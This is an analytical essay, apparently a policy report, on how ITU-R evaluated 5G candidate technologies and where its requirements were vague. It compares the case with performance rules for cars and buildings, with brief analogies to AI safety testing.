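The detailed answers are stronger evidence of failure than the totals. Four groups (the 5G Infrastructure Association, 5GMF, the 5G India Forum and China's CIRAT, an alliance of industry and research bodies) assessed the same eight spectral-efficiency values for indoor and dense urban networks. All four found that the design met the same one value and missed the other seven, while BNRist found that it met all eight. The agreement among the four groups suggests a real shortfall in the design, unless they shared a mistaken assumption.

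ITU's reports on the case mention no connection between BNRist and Nufront. Both are Chinese, but a shared country is not evidence of a connection. CIRAT, also Chinese, was one of the five groups that found failures in both broadband and low-latency service.

The reopened evaluation of 2021 also covered EUHT, and 5GMF's work in that round shows how much a result can depend on what a simulation includes. A control channel carries the instructions that tell a phone when and how to receive its data. If the phone misses them, it can lose the data however good the data channel is. When 5GMF included the performance of EUHT's control channel in its simulation of a whole network, it found that EUHT missed spectral-efficiency requirements in all three broadband environments. The group noted that the control channel's normal mode does not repeat its messages, which makes it less reliable. EUHT did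 not qualify, and IT-Online reported that DECT was the only candidate that did in that round.

Nufront submitted a revised version in early 2022. Six groups registered to evaluate it, but ATIS and the Canadian group did not deliver final reports. The other four groups' results are in ITU's *The outcome for the “Nufront Proponent” for the evaluation, consensus building* (2022). "Yes" means the candidate met every requirement in that environment, "no" means it missed at least one, and a dash means the group gave no overall verdict.

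| Test environment (2022) | 5G India Forum | 5GMF | BNRist | Wireless World Research Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband, indoor hotspot | No | No | Yes | – |
| Broadband, dense urban | No | No | Yes | – |
| Broadband, rural | No | – | Yes | – |
| Machine-type, wider urban area | No | – | Yes | No |
| Low-latency, wider urban area | No | No | Yes | No |

ITU-R acknowledged that these results led to "different views" on whether EUHT passed, but concluded that the results, "when taken together", showed that EUHT did not meet the requirements in all five environments. It did not explain whether BNRist's evaluation was flawed or, if so, how.

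Nufront tried again in early 2024. This time three groups registered and all three reported. To avoid duplicating work, Working Party 5D discussed letting them concentrate on the requirements that the previous version had missed, though they remained free to test everything. BNRist did not take part. ITU's *The outcome for the “Nufront Proponent” for the evaluation, consensus building* (2025) contains no yes at all:

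| Test environment (2025) | ARIB | 5G India Forum | Wireless World Research Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband, indoor hotspot | No | No | No |
| Broadband, dense urban | No | No | No |
| Broadband, rural | – | No | – |
| Machine-type, wider urban area | No | No | No |
| Low-latency, wider urban area | No | No | – |

ITU-R again found that the results "taken together" ruled the candidate out. One of the three evaluators, ARIB, is among the standards bodies behind 3GPP, whose technology competes with Nufront's. A conflict of interest can hurt a candidate as well as help it, and the IMT process relied on other groups to offset it. In this case they did, because the other two groups also reported failures. Both found them in every environment where ARIB did, except the low-latency one, where only the 5G India Forum agreed with ARIB.

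### How ITU-R combined conflicting reports

In a circular sent during the first round, the ITU said that the working party would "complete consultation on the evaluation results and consensus building" before deciding. None of the outcome reports contains a voting rule, a weighting for different groups or a minimum number of evaluations.

The most detailed guidance concerned the reopened cases. Blust (2021), in *Approach for consideration of Evaluation Reports prior to Option 2*, proposed that the new evaluations should be "a primary basis" for the decision. If a returning group did not retest a requirement, its earlier answer (yes, no or inconclusive) carried over, marked with an asterisk. The reports of groups that did not return stayed on file, but none of their answers carried over and the new summary had no column for them.

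For DECT, this rule removed two of the three failures from the new summary, although neither group had withdrawn its finding. Blust's reason was that the new evaluations might draw on information the earlier ones had lacked, so comparing them would not be "like for like". That is a fair point about stale evidence, and ITU-R had also invited the existing groups to take part again. But evaluation takes time and money, so a group may stay away even if it still believes its earlier result. Under a stricter process, ITU-R could have asked the absent groups whether the new material changed their minds, or explained publicly why their objections no longer applied.

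ITU-R withheld acceptance whenever at least one group reported that a candidate failed an environment it needed to pass. It accepted candidates when the groups reported only passes, partial passes and inconclusive results. At least one group reported such a failure for DECT-2020 NR in 2020, but none did in 2021, and ITU-R then accepted it. EUHT continued to have at least one reported failure, and ITU-R did not accept it. ITU-R did not publish this as a rule, and with so few disputed cases the pattern may be a coincidence.

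A rule of this kind would make some sense, because a candidate has to meet every requirement. One sound demonstration of failure is enough to rule it out, however many groups pass it on other points, so counting votes would be the wrong method. Deciding whether a reported failure is sound is harder, because it requires comparing the groups' assumptions, software and data. If ITU-R treated every reported failure as decisive, a single mistaken or hostile evaluator could block a good design.

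The treatment of inconclusive results is harder to defend. Blust's standard in 2020 was that ITU-R should have no doubt. A year later, ITU-R accepted DECT-2020 NR although three of the six groups had reached no conclusion on low-latency performance. ITU-R may have found the three positive evaluations thorough enough to settle the matter, and it also had the proponent's self-evaluation. Its outcome report lists the verdicts and confirms that the design passed, but does not explain the decision.

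### Neutral requirements and familiar tools

The IMT requirements applied to every design, but evaluators had to test designs with the software they had. The Canadian group wrote that parts of its simulator had been built for other candidates and did not suit Nufront's design, EUHT. This limited what the group could conclude in 2020. It found that EUHT met the requirements for peak data rate, peak spectral efficiency, energy efficiency and bandwidth, which can be checked without simulation. Its results were inconclusive for average spectral efficiency, reliability and connection density, which require simulation.

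An unfamiliar design can therefore be at a disadvantage even when the requirements are fair. Ten groups reported on 3GPP's single technology, and an evaluator who has built a simulator for it can reuse much of that work for similar designs. A proponent with a different approach needs volunteers to write new software for a candidate that may never win approval. If no one does, the candidate's evaluation ends up with blanks and inconclusive results, as DECT's did in 2020. An AI safety test designed around a particular kind of model could put unusual systems at the same disadvantage.

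Unsuitable tools do not explain every failure. Four groups produced matching results for EUHT in 2020, and 5GMF traced part of the problem to a specific feature of EUHT's control channel. But a reader who sees only "no" or "inconclusive" can't tell whether the design or the software fell short unless the evaluator publishes its assumptions. Ideally, the evaluator would also show that its simulator gives sensible results for that design.

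Groups were free to add methods, and one added its own for relays, devices that pass messages along for other devices. This helps groups test unusual designs properly, but it also means that two groups may no longer be running the same test.

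## Where were the IMT targets vague, or met only on paper?

The disputes over DECT and Nufront were about whether a design met the 5G requirements. But depending on how ITU-R worded a requirement, a design can meet it and still give users much less than the headline figure suggests. The table shows how ITU's February 2017 draft worded five requirements and what each one leaves open.

| Requirement | ITU's wording | What it leaves open |
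|---|---|---|
| User experienced data rate | "the bandwidth assumption does not form part of the requirement" | How much spectrum the network uses |
| Latency for user data | "unloaded conditions (i.e., a single user)" | What happens on a busy network |
| Latency for waking | "a most 'battery efficient' state (e.g. Idle state)" | Which standby state to start from |
| Interruption when moving | "the shortest time duration supported by the system" | How long interruptions usually last |
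| Energy efficiency | "a high sleep ratio and long sleep duration" | How high and how long |

The energy requirement has no threshold. The latency limit for user data is exact, but it applies to conditions that few users ever experience.

### Spectrum outside the requirement

A proponent can often reach a data-rate target by assuming more spectrum. 3GPP's evaluation of its own designs, published in Europe as ETSI's *Study on self evaluation towards IMT-2020 submission* (2024), includes a clear example. The evaluation covers both NR, 3GPP's new 5G radio, and LTE, the 4G technology that formed part of its combined submission.

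ITU required an indoor network to carry 10 Mbit/s per square metre. LTE reached 10.20 or 10.25, depending on the model of how signals spread through the building. To get there, 3GPP assumed 520 MHz of downlink spectrum, in 26 carriers of 20 MHz each. With one carrier fewer, the same network would have reached about 9.8 or 9.9 and failed. The test used frequencies around 4 GHz, where few operators could devote 520 MHz to a single building.

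The peak data rate has the same weakness. The 5G Infrastructure Association (2019) calculated a peak of 78 Gbit/s for NR below 6 GHz, nearly four times the required 20 Gbit/s, by adding up sixteen carriers of 100 MHz. One such carrier gives 4.9 Gbit/s, even with eight data streams and no errors, so a customer whose operator has only one can't get near the requirement.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the bandwidth out. Governments decide how much spectrum operators get, a fixed amount might favour designs made for particular bands, and the efficiency minimums still apply. But someone who reads only "100 Mbit/s" or "20 Gbit/s" is likely to think the speed depends on the technology alone.

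### Ideal conditions

The one-millisecond limit covers only the radio network's share of the delay, not the journey across the operator's core network and the internet. It also assumes a single user, a nearly empty packet and a phone that is already active. These restrictions make the test repeatable and separate the design's performance from how well an operator runs its network. But they also make a pass weak evidence of how a video call would perform on a crowded train.

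For other requirements, the result depends on when the clock starts and stops. ITU allowed 20 milliseconds for a phone to wake from a battery-saving state and begin transferring data. 3GPP broke this down into ten steps for LTE. It counted the first step, waiting for a chance to contact the network, as zero because the wake-up had not yet begun. It also counted the last step as zero, because data transfer starts at that point. The other eight steps add up to exactly 20 milliseconds:

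1 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 7 = 20

That sum is for the version of LTE that uses separate frequencies for sending and receiving. In the other version, sending and receiving take turns on the same frequencies, so a phone may have to wait before it can transmit. For uplink data, 3GPP reported results only for selected starting moments when the phone never has to wait, and these also came to 20 milliseconds.

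For NR, 3GPP began timing from an "inactive" state, in which the network stores the phone's connection details and can resume the connection quickly. This was allowed because ITU had named the idle state only as an example.

The requirement for zero interruption when a phone moves is the weakest of the group. 3GPP considered two situations for NR, one where the phone switches between radio beams within the same cell and one where it keeps its main cell while adding or dropping extra ones. The interruption is zero in both because the phone never loses its main connection. But neither situation includes a handover from one main cell to another, which is what most people would understand by moving between base stations.

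3GPP did analyse that handover for LTE. It reached zero interruption time by combining two techniques in a phone with two receivers, but only where the signal takes about the same time to reach the old and new cells.

NR passed because ITU asked only for the shortest interruption the system supports, and a system can meet that target in a single favourable situation. An AI rule would have the same flaw if it limited a model's lowest rate of harmful answers across all the ways of testing it, because almost any model could pass by doing well on the easiest test.

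The target of a million devices per square kilometre is also easier to meet than it sounds. It assumes that each device sends one 32-byte message every two hours and that the network has ten seconds to deliver it. 3GPP calculated that NR could serve about 36 million devices per square kilometre with base stations 500 metres apart, and between 1.3 and 1.5 million with base stations 1,732 metres apart.

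ITU-R permitted two simulation methods for this requirement, and 3GPP used the simpler one for NR. That method assumes that transmissions from different devices never collide, and it leaves out the time a device takes to connect. The connection time may hardly matter when ten seconds are available. Collisions could matter more, especially where the margin is only about 30%. For the LTE technologies designed for simple devices, 3GPP used both methods.

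### Requirements without a number

Base stations send out regular signals so that phones can find the network, and they can sleep between them. ETSI lists results for NR with these signals 5 to 160 milliseconds apart. Depending on the settings, the network sleeps 80% to 99.84% of the time, in stretches of 4 to 159.5 milliseconds. 3GPP concluded that NR met the requirement, and ITU wrote "Yes" beside it in its 2020 outcome report.

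The longest sleep is about forty times the shortest, and an evaluator can't tell from ITU's wording whether 4 milliseconds is long enough. Without a threshold, errors also don't affect whether a technology passes. For one type of LTE cell, 3GPP's text gives a sleep ratio of 97.5% and its summary table gives 93.75%, but LTE passes with either figure.

The energy efficiency requirement doesn't measure energy. It covers idle networks through sleep and busy ones through average spectral efficiency, which measures how well a design uses spectrum, not electricity. ITU-R had some excuse, because it was evaluating specifications, and energy use depends largely on the equipment that manufacturers build. But in that case, it might have been better to require proponents to describe their design's energy efficiency than to set a requirement they could pass.

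The same problem came up in the preparations for 6G. Ericsson, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica and TIM put forward target values in June 2025 on behalf of a European industry association, in 6G-IA's *Contribution to ITU-R Working Party 5D liaison statement to external organizations* (2025). They proposed figures for most of the traditional requirements but wrote "Target values are not applicable" beside five items:

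- coverage
- AI-related capabilities
- security
- resilience
- interoperability

They suggested that evaluators could check the AI-related capabilities by inspection. For security, resilience and interoperability, they suggested either inspection or a move to the submission template, which sets no minimum. They preferred the template for coverage, and had not yet decided on values for energy efficiency or sensing.

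ITU-R did not have to follow this proposal. Lee lists both "AI-related requirements" and "resilience and extended connectivity" among the 20 requirements in the draft that ITU-R agreed in February 2026, but a listed requirement can have no numerical minimum, as energy efficiency did for 5G. Lee also notes that proponents will supply information on link distance, another new item, through tables in the submission template.

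The five items without proposed targets have no single set of conditions that represents all the possibilities. Resilience, for example, depends on what goes wrong, and security depends on who attacks. Companies with decades of experience measuring radio performance did not propose a number for either.

### India's rural test and 5Gi

A test's conditions also determine whose needs it reflects. India persuaded ITU to add a rural configuration called "low mobility large cell", which CEWiT, an Indian wireless research centre, helped to develop through TSDSI. According to CEWiT's *LMLC (Low Mobility Large Cell) in IMT2020*, the configuration represents people who move slowly, or not at all, in villages and farms spread over a large area.

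Most rural tests had emphasised fast-moving users, such as train passengers. In an Indian village, distance is often the harder problem, because an operator may be able to afford only a few widely spaced base stations. A phone transmits with much less power than a base station, so the uplink from the phone usually fails first.

The February 2017 draft put the base stations 8 km apart. An evaluation report posted by ITU-R for the later assessment puts them 6 km apart, at 700 MHz. If the layout is otherwise the same, each base station covers about 44% less area, which makes the test considerably easier.

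ITU also applied only some of the rural requirements to this configuration. A design had to reach the rural average for spectral efficiency, but not the minimum for the 5th-percentile user. A network could therefore pass while giving very poor service to the people farthest from the mast, who were the main reason for the test. In the other environments, the 5th-percentile minimum was meant to prevent this.

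TSDSI built its own candidate around rural coverage. It took 3GPP's design and changed it in a few places, mainly so that phones could transmit at higher power and reach more distant masts. ITU-R accepted the candidate in 2020 based on two outside evaluation reports, and it became known as 5Gi.

Indian mobile operators were wary of a separate national version, which could have raised equipment costs and complicated roaming. In December 2021, 3GPP and TSDSI agreed to bring 5Gi's features into the main 3GPP specifications as part of Release 17. This gave India some influence over the global standard, but 5Gi did not last as a separate technology.

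The large-cell test did not shut out competitors, though it may look as if a country wrote it to suit its own design. 3GPP evaluated NR and LTE in that configuration too, and ITU found that both of 3GPP's submissions met the rural requirements. The test also added a real need that richer countries could easily have overlooked. But it shows that a requirement can treat all technologies alike and still favour some users over others, since somebody has to choose the places and people that the test represents.

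The 6G rules leave part of that choice to the proponents. Lee reports that proponents should test spectral efficiency and mobility in at least one of three configurations, labelled A, B and C. ITU-R "highly" encourages them to test a fourth, D. Those that test D should report the results, but a proponent that expects to do badly in it can skip the test.

### Losing control of the 4G label

In October 2010, ITU announced that LTE-Advanced and 802.16m had qualified as IMT-Advanced, and described them as true 4G. No operator was yet running a commercial network with either. But in the United States, Sprint was already selling WiMAX, the predecessor of 802.16m, as 4G, and T-Mobile had begun calling an upgraded 3G network 4G.

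ITU took a much looser position in a press release on 6 December 2010. It still considered IMT-Advanced to be 4G, but acknowledged that "4G" had no definition and that others might also apply it to LTE, WiMAX, and improved 3G systems that performed substantially better than the first 3G networks.

ITU did not lower its technical requirements or recognize the earlier systems as IMT-Advanced, and engineers could still look up which technologies had passed. But most of the public had never heard of IMT-Advanced. The network behind a "4G" phone sold in 2011 usually did not meet ITU's requirements, and customers could not tell from the name whether it did.

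ITU had little choice, because it did not own the term and could not stop operators from using it. But a label that anyone can use is worth less to a company that has earned it. An AI safety standard would face the same problem if developers could call a model "safe" or "frontier-tested" without passing the test. To prevent this, the standards body would need a trademark or a law against false claims.

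### Did 5G meet its low-latency targets?

The most serious accusation against the 5G process comes from a reader's comment on IEEE ComSoc's blog post *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026). The reader alleges that none of the accepted 5G technologies (3GPP's, India's and DECT's) met the targets for ultra-reliable and low-latency communication, and that ITU-R put them in the official standard anyway.

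The comment contains no measurements. It also gives the limit for waking from a battery-saving state as 10 milliseconds, but ITU's draft set the limit at 20 and encouraged proponents to aim lower, for example at 10.

3GPP's figures contradict the accusation, at least for some settings. The table gives one-way delays for NR, in milliseconds, for an ordinary phone when the first transmission succeeds. 5G divides time into slots, which last half a millisecond at the 30 kHz subcarrier spacing shown here. A short transmission lasts one-seventh of a slot.

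| Arrangement | Down | Up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frequencies, short transmission | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Separate frequencies, full slot | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| Shared frequencies, short transmission | 0.65 | 1.36 |
| Shared frequencies, full slot | 1.26 | 2.16 |

NR meets the one-millisecond limit in both directions only in the first row. In the last two rows, the network gives three of every five slots to the downlink and one to the uplink, and splits the other between them, so a phone often has to wait to transmit. ETSI lists 24 uplink results for this arrangement at 30 kHz, including some for faster phones and some that allow for transmission errors. All 24 exceed one millisecond, and the lowest is 1.10 milliseconds. Commercial 5G networks commonly use this kind of arrangement.

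An operator can get below the one-millisecond limit by using wider subcarriers or adding a second uplink band, so 3GPP concluded that NR met the requirement "in a wide range of configurations". This was enough to pass because ITU-R asked whether the design could meet the limit, not whether every network built from it would.

The delay figures are also calculations that depend on assumptions about how fast the equipment works. 3GPP notes that its assumed processing time for base stations is for evaluation only and may vary in practice. It also assumed that phones check for instructions as often as the design allows, and that they can transmit without first requesting permission.

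The evidence for reliability comes from simulation. ITU required a 99.999% chance of delivery, which allows ten lost packets in a million. The lowest of 3GPP's results with separate frequencies for sending and receiving is 99.9992%, or about eight lost packets in a million. Most entries list only one sample, so they give little evidence of how much the result would change with another team's software.

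Outside evaluators agreed with 3GPP. The 5G Infrastructure Association's interim report confirmed 3GPP's self-evaluation and found no gaps or deficiencies in the submission. Like 3GPP, the association calculated latency rather than measuring it, and it settled open questions about assumptions with 3GPP's own experts. Its supporters included Huawei, Intel and Nokia. Its agreement is good evidence that the calculated delays follow from the specification, but weaker evidence that real equipment is as fast as 3GPP assumed.

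The accusation is better supported for DECT, given the three failures reported in 2020, although no group reported a failure in the second evaluation.

According to a second, narrower comment on the same IEEE ComSoc post, 3GPP declared Release 16 of its specifications frozen in June 2020 but did not finish the improvements for low-latency service until December 2022. The first two versions of the official 5G standard therefore lacked them. If the dates are right, some features arrived well after ITU-R's decision. That would undermine the decision only if 3GPP's passing results depended on those features, and the comment does not show that they did.

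Measurements of live networks are closer to what the first commenter seems to have in mind. In *An In-Depth Measurement Analysis of 5G mmWave PHY Latency and Its Impact on End-to-End Delay*, Fezeu and colleagues (2023) found that the radio link in commercial 5G networks using very high frequencies could deliver data in less than a millisecond, but rarely did. Poor signals, repeated transmissions, scheduling and movement all added delay. Consumer speed tests typically show tens of milliseconds, but they measure a round trip that includes the core network and the internet, so they aren't comparable with ITU's limit.

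ITU had answered this kind of complaint in advance. Its draft says the requirements are not meant to describe "how the RITs/SRITs might perform in actual deployments", where conditions could differ from those in ITU's reports. This fairly answers the claim that ITU-R accepted technologies that failed its tests, and the published evidence supports ITU-R on 3GPP's designs. But it doesn't help a factory owner who bought a 5G network expecting one-millisecond control of a robot. Slow results from a busy network can't show that ITU-R was wrong to pass the design, so the process gives ITU-R no way to learn from them.

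### Vague drafting, marketing or gaming?

The evidence of vague drafting is strong, because anyone can read the wording. Some gaps have sensible explanations, such as that a specification's electricity use is hard to measure. Others look avoidable, since ITU-R could have set the target for the typical interruption instead of the shortest one, or named the standby state from which a phone must wake.

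The evidence of misleading marketing is also strong for 4G, where operators used the name for systems that had not qualified and ITU publicly accepted this. For 5G, the problem is more that people quote the "one millisecond" latency figure without its conditions.

Deliberate gaming would mean that a proponent knowingly exploited the wording of a requirement to pass with a design that missed the requirement's purpose. ITU's reports, the evaluations and 3GPP's self-evaluation document no such case, and neither comment on the IEEE ComSoc blog provides evidence of one. The closest case is 3GPP's treatment of moving phones, which met the requirement as worded but didn't cover an ordinary handover between main NR cells. But 3GPP disclosed the situations it had considered, as well as the 520 MHz and the selected starting moments, and any evaluator could have objected. Carmakers who cheated in emissions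 tests, by contrast, hid the software they used.

The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because ITU-R never tests finished equipment. Companies also have less need to game a test that they helped to write, since they can openly argue for easier targets. In its 2025 proposal for 6G, 6G-IA suggested a latency of one millisecond and a reliability of 99.999% for the most demanding services, the same figures as for 5G. Ericsson and Nokia, two of the companies behind the proposal, also help to write the 3GPP specifications that will have to meet the final targets. They may have had good technical reasons for keeping the old figures, and ITU-R's other members were free to insist on stricter ones.

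## What went wrong with performance rules in other industries?

A car with a computer can behave differently when it is being evaluated, unlike a specification on paper. Volkswagen sold millions of diesels that did this, meeting their emissions limit in the laboratory and exceeding it many times over on the road.

Performance rules have also failed without that kind of cheating. In the United States, carmakers strengthened the side of the car hit in a crash test and sometimes neglected the other side. In New Zealand, a building code with vague goals let builders put up thousands of homes that leaked, and the damage took years to appear.

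### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

A limit on car emissions is a typical performance requirement. To check that a car meets it, technicians put the car on rollers and drive it through a fixed sequence of speeds. The standard US sequence lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Regulators publish the sequence so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but this means carmakers also know exactly how the car will be driven.

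In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reverse-engineered the engine software to find out how Volkswagen used its knowledge of the official tests. When the engine started, the software selected a low-emission mode and began comparing the distance covered with the time elapsed. For each official test, it stored upper and lower limits on the distance at every moment. A car being tested on rollers stayed within the limits for one of the tests, but in ordinary traffic it eventually went outside the limits for all of them, and the software then switched to weaker emission controls.

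Versions from 2007 stored five such profiles and versions from 2009 stored seven. Some software dated December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, also checked the steering wheel angle. The detection didn't need to be very accurate, because if the software misclassified a normal drive as a test, the car ran cleaner than usual.

Volkswagen had a practical reason to turn down the emission controls. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. Contag and colleagues cite a legal complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000.

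The discovery came from outside the official testing system. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, hired West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with portable instruments on board. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these nitrogen oxide results:

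| Car | On the road | On the laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route | No laboratory test in this study |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, so the comparison favored the cars. Car C shows that a diesel could meet the limit on most of the routes.

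In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking the law by installing software that lowered its diesel cars' emissions during tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the limit. Scientific American reported that Volkswagen admitted 11 million vehicles worldwide carried the software.

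Carmakers had exploited the test before. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture, and emitted too much carbon monoxide, whenever the air conditioning was on. The official test was run with the air conditioning off. Contag and colleagues also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X, which cut back one of its emission controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, roughly when a standard test would end. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test.

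But hidden software explains only part of the gap between laboratory and road. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. According to an article from the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, by a factor of more than six on average. These carmakers mostly didn't hide what they were doing and argued that legal exemptions covered it. ICCT (2015) also distinguishes Volkswagen's illegal device from the legal loopholes that let other companies follow the letter of the rules. Better policing of fraud would not have closed those loopholes.

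The European Union was preparing a remedy before the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) describes a working group that was adding real-driving tests to the approval process for new cars, and the tests became part of approval for new models in 2017. The EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own testing, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

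Road tests are harder for a car's software to recognise than laboratory tests, but also less repeatable. In the laboratory, car B's three runs averaged 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.002. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, it averaged 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.21. It met the limit on flat stretches with cruise control on, so a regulator who tested only on flat motorways could have missed the problem.

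### Crash tests and the untested side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, introduced a crash test for frontal collisions with objects such as trees and poles. The car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side. The impact bypasses the main structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash.

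Carmakers responded quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good". IIHS then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Did both sides look alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes |
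| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No |

*Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) attributes most of the difference to how far the car's structure was pushed into the cabin. In the RAV4, the structure was pushed in 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. An inspector could not have found all of these weaknesses by looking, because the Forester looked symmetrical even with its bumper cover off, yet its passenger side gave way much more than its driver's side.

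None of this was secret or illegal. IIHS had even encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, since every car has a driver. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in US frontal crashes in 2014.

Another check suggests that the tests themselves shaped the designs. IIHS also ran an older crash test, which strikes 40% of the car's front, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did well, although IIHS had only ever rated the driver's side. Its engineers pointed out that many models undergo the older test in countries where the driver sits on the right, so manufacturers have to strengthen both sides for it, whereas no other organisation ran the newer test. Two cars are a small sample, but the explanation is convincing.

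IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to Automotive Fleet's *10 Cars Excel in IIHS Passenger-Side Crash Test* (2017), and by 2023 nearly every new model IIHS tested did well on both sides. The pattern repeated in the back seat. When IIHS put a dummy there in 2022, only two of 15 small SUVs protected it well enough for a good rating, InsuranceNewsNet's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reported.

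### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules in 1991 with a performance-based code. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes a law that set broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders find cheaper ways to achieve them. The law didn't require inspections during construction. Developers could either ask the local council to certify a building or hire a private certifier, whose certificate the council had to accept.

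Builders adopted new kinds of outer wall, including large cladding panels and synthetic stucco. Neither councils nor private certifiers could judge whether these would keep the rain out. An official inquiry later found that the code lacked detail on moisture from outside and that there were no approved methods for making a building weathertight. On weathertightness, the code was closer to a high-level principle than to a performance requirement.

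Competition weakened the checking, an outcome May calls "a race to the bottom". Some councils avoided strict enforcement because they wanted development, and a developer could choose both where to build and who would certify the result.

Symptoms began to appear in the mid-1990s, but the problem didn't become a national crisis until 2002. Reports at the time suggested up to 18,000 homes might be affected, and later estimates were far higher. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the financial liability.

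In theory, the prospect of paying for repairs should have made builders careful, but when the bills arrived, several large construction firms went into receivership and insurers stopped covering certifiers. Many owners sued their councils instead. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*, a later study of the case, also identifies weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code as a cause. Lessons from one area were therefore slow to reach the people who could change the rules.

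The official inquiries still supported performance-based regulation, and the government didn't return to the old detailed rules. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the system that replaced the failed one in 2004 was still performance-based but more conservative. So the case is stronger evidence against vague goals and weak inspection than against performance requirements in general. But a precise limit on moisture would not have been enough, because inspectors would also have needed a quick test that could predict how a wall would cope with years of rain.

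### Coglianese's account of success and failure

Coglianese has used all three industries as warnings. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), he argues that performance-based regulation "can only be as good as a regulator's ability to monitor outcomes". If a regulator can't check the result, a company can use the freedom meant for finding cheaper solutions to save money by only appearing to comply.

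The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) warns that companies and campaigners may still fight over a performance rule in court, despite its flexibility. It adds that companies may cheat, as Volkswagen did, or "teach to the test" by meeting the standard in whatever way suits them best, even if that does less for the public.

The remaining danger Coglianese describes is tunnel vision, where a regulator measures one goal and forgets another. US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults couldn't open them easily either, so some left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators eventually added a requirement that adults be able to open the containers. Similarly, the original air bag test used a dummy the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it killed children and smaller adults in otherwise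 minor crashes.

Coglianese (2017) argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance rules work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor the result. He doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon these rules, and he stresses that they vary too much for a general verdict, including in how regulators determine performance and who has to prove compliance.

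Defenders of performance standards accept many of these warnings. Montgomery and McLaughlin offer agencies principles for deciding when a performance standard is preferable to a design standard, and for avoiding the pitfalls. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, recommends a clear plan for compliance testing and large penalties where cheating is likely or would do serious damage. The disagreement is mostly about whether officials should start by assuming that performance standards are better. Coglianese thinks they have been too ready to do so.

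The history of diesel engines suggests that penalties alone aren't enough, because a large fine does little to deter a company that doesn't expect to be caught. In 1998 the EPA sued makers of truck engines whose on-board computers allegedly put responsiveness ahead of emissions control on the road. Coglianese and Nash note in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the $83 million settlement was then the largest the EPA had collected. Volkswagen began selling its rigged cars in the United States about a decade later, and eventually faced a $14.7 billion judgment.

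### A case that worked

The defenders' best evidence comes from the same crash tests that left out the passenger's side. IIHS (2026) estimates that vehicle improvements in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers compared death rates in vehicles rated good with those in vehicles rated lower, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had not risen.

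IIHS was assessing its own programme, and some of those improvements might have happened anyway. The safety benefit also varies widely between tests. Drivers of cars with a good rating in the original side test are 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of poor-rated cars, according to IIHS (2025). For the driver-side small-overlap test, the reduction is only 12%, though that figure covers all frontal crashes because US crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes. Even if the true total is well below 48,352, the programme looks like a success.

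It is a ratings programme, not a regulation, so a carmaker can legally sell a car with a poor rating. But the ratings state results and leave the design open, and IIHS calls its headlight ratings "technology-neutral". Several conditions helped:

- Instruments in the dummy and measurements of the cabin give engineers definite results.
- IIHS chooses its crashes by studying the ones that kill and injure people.
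- The tests use complete cars, and the surest way for a manufacturer to pass is to build a car that protects the dummy.
- Deaths and insurance claims keep arriving after a car goes on sale, so IIHS can see what its tests have missed.

IIHS also changes its tests when they stop being useful. After finding that people were still dying in severe side crashes, it introduced a side test in 2021 with 82% more crash energy. It stopped testing roof strength in 2022, once federal rules had caught up.

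### Four conditions for a performance rule

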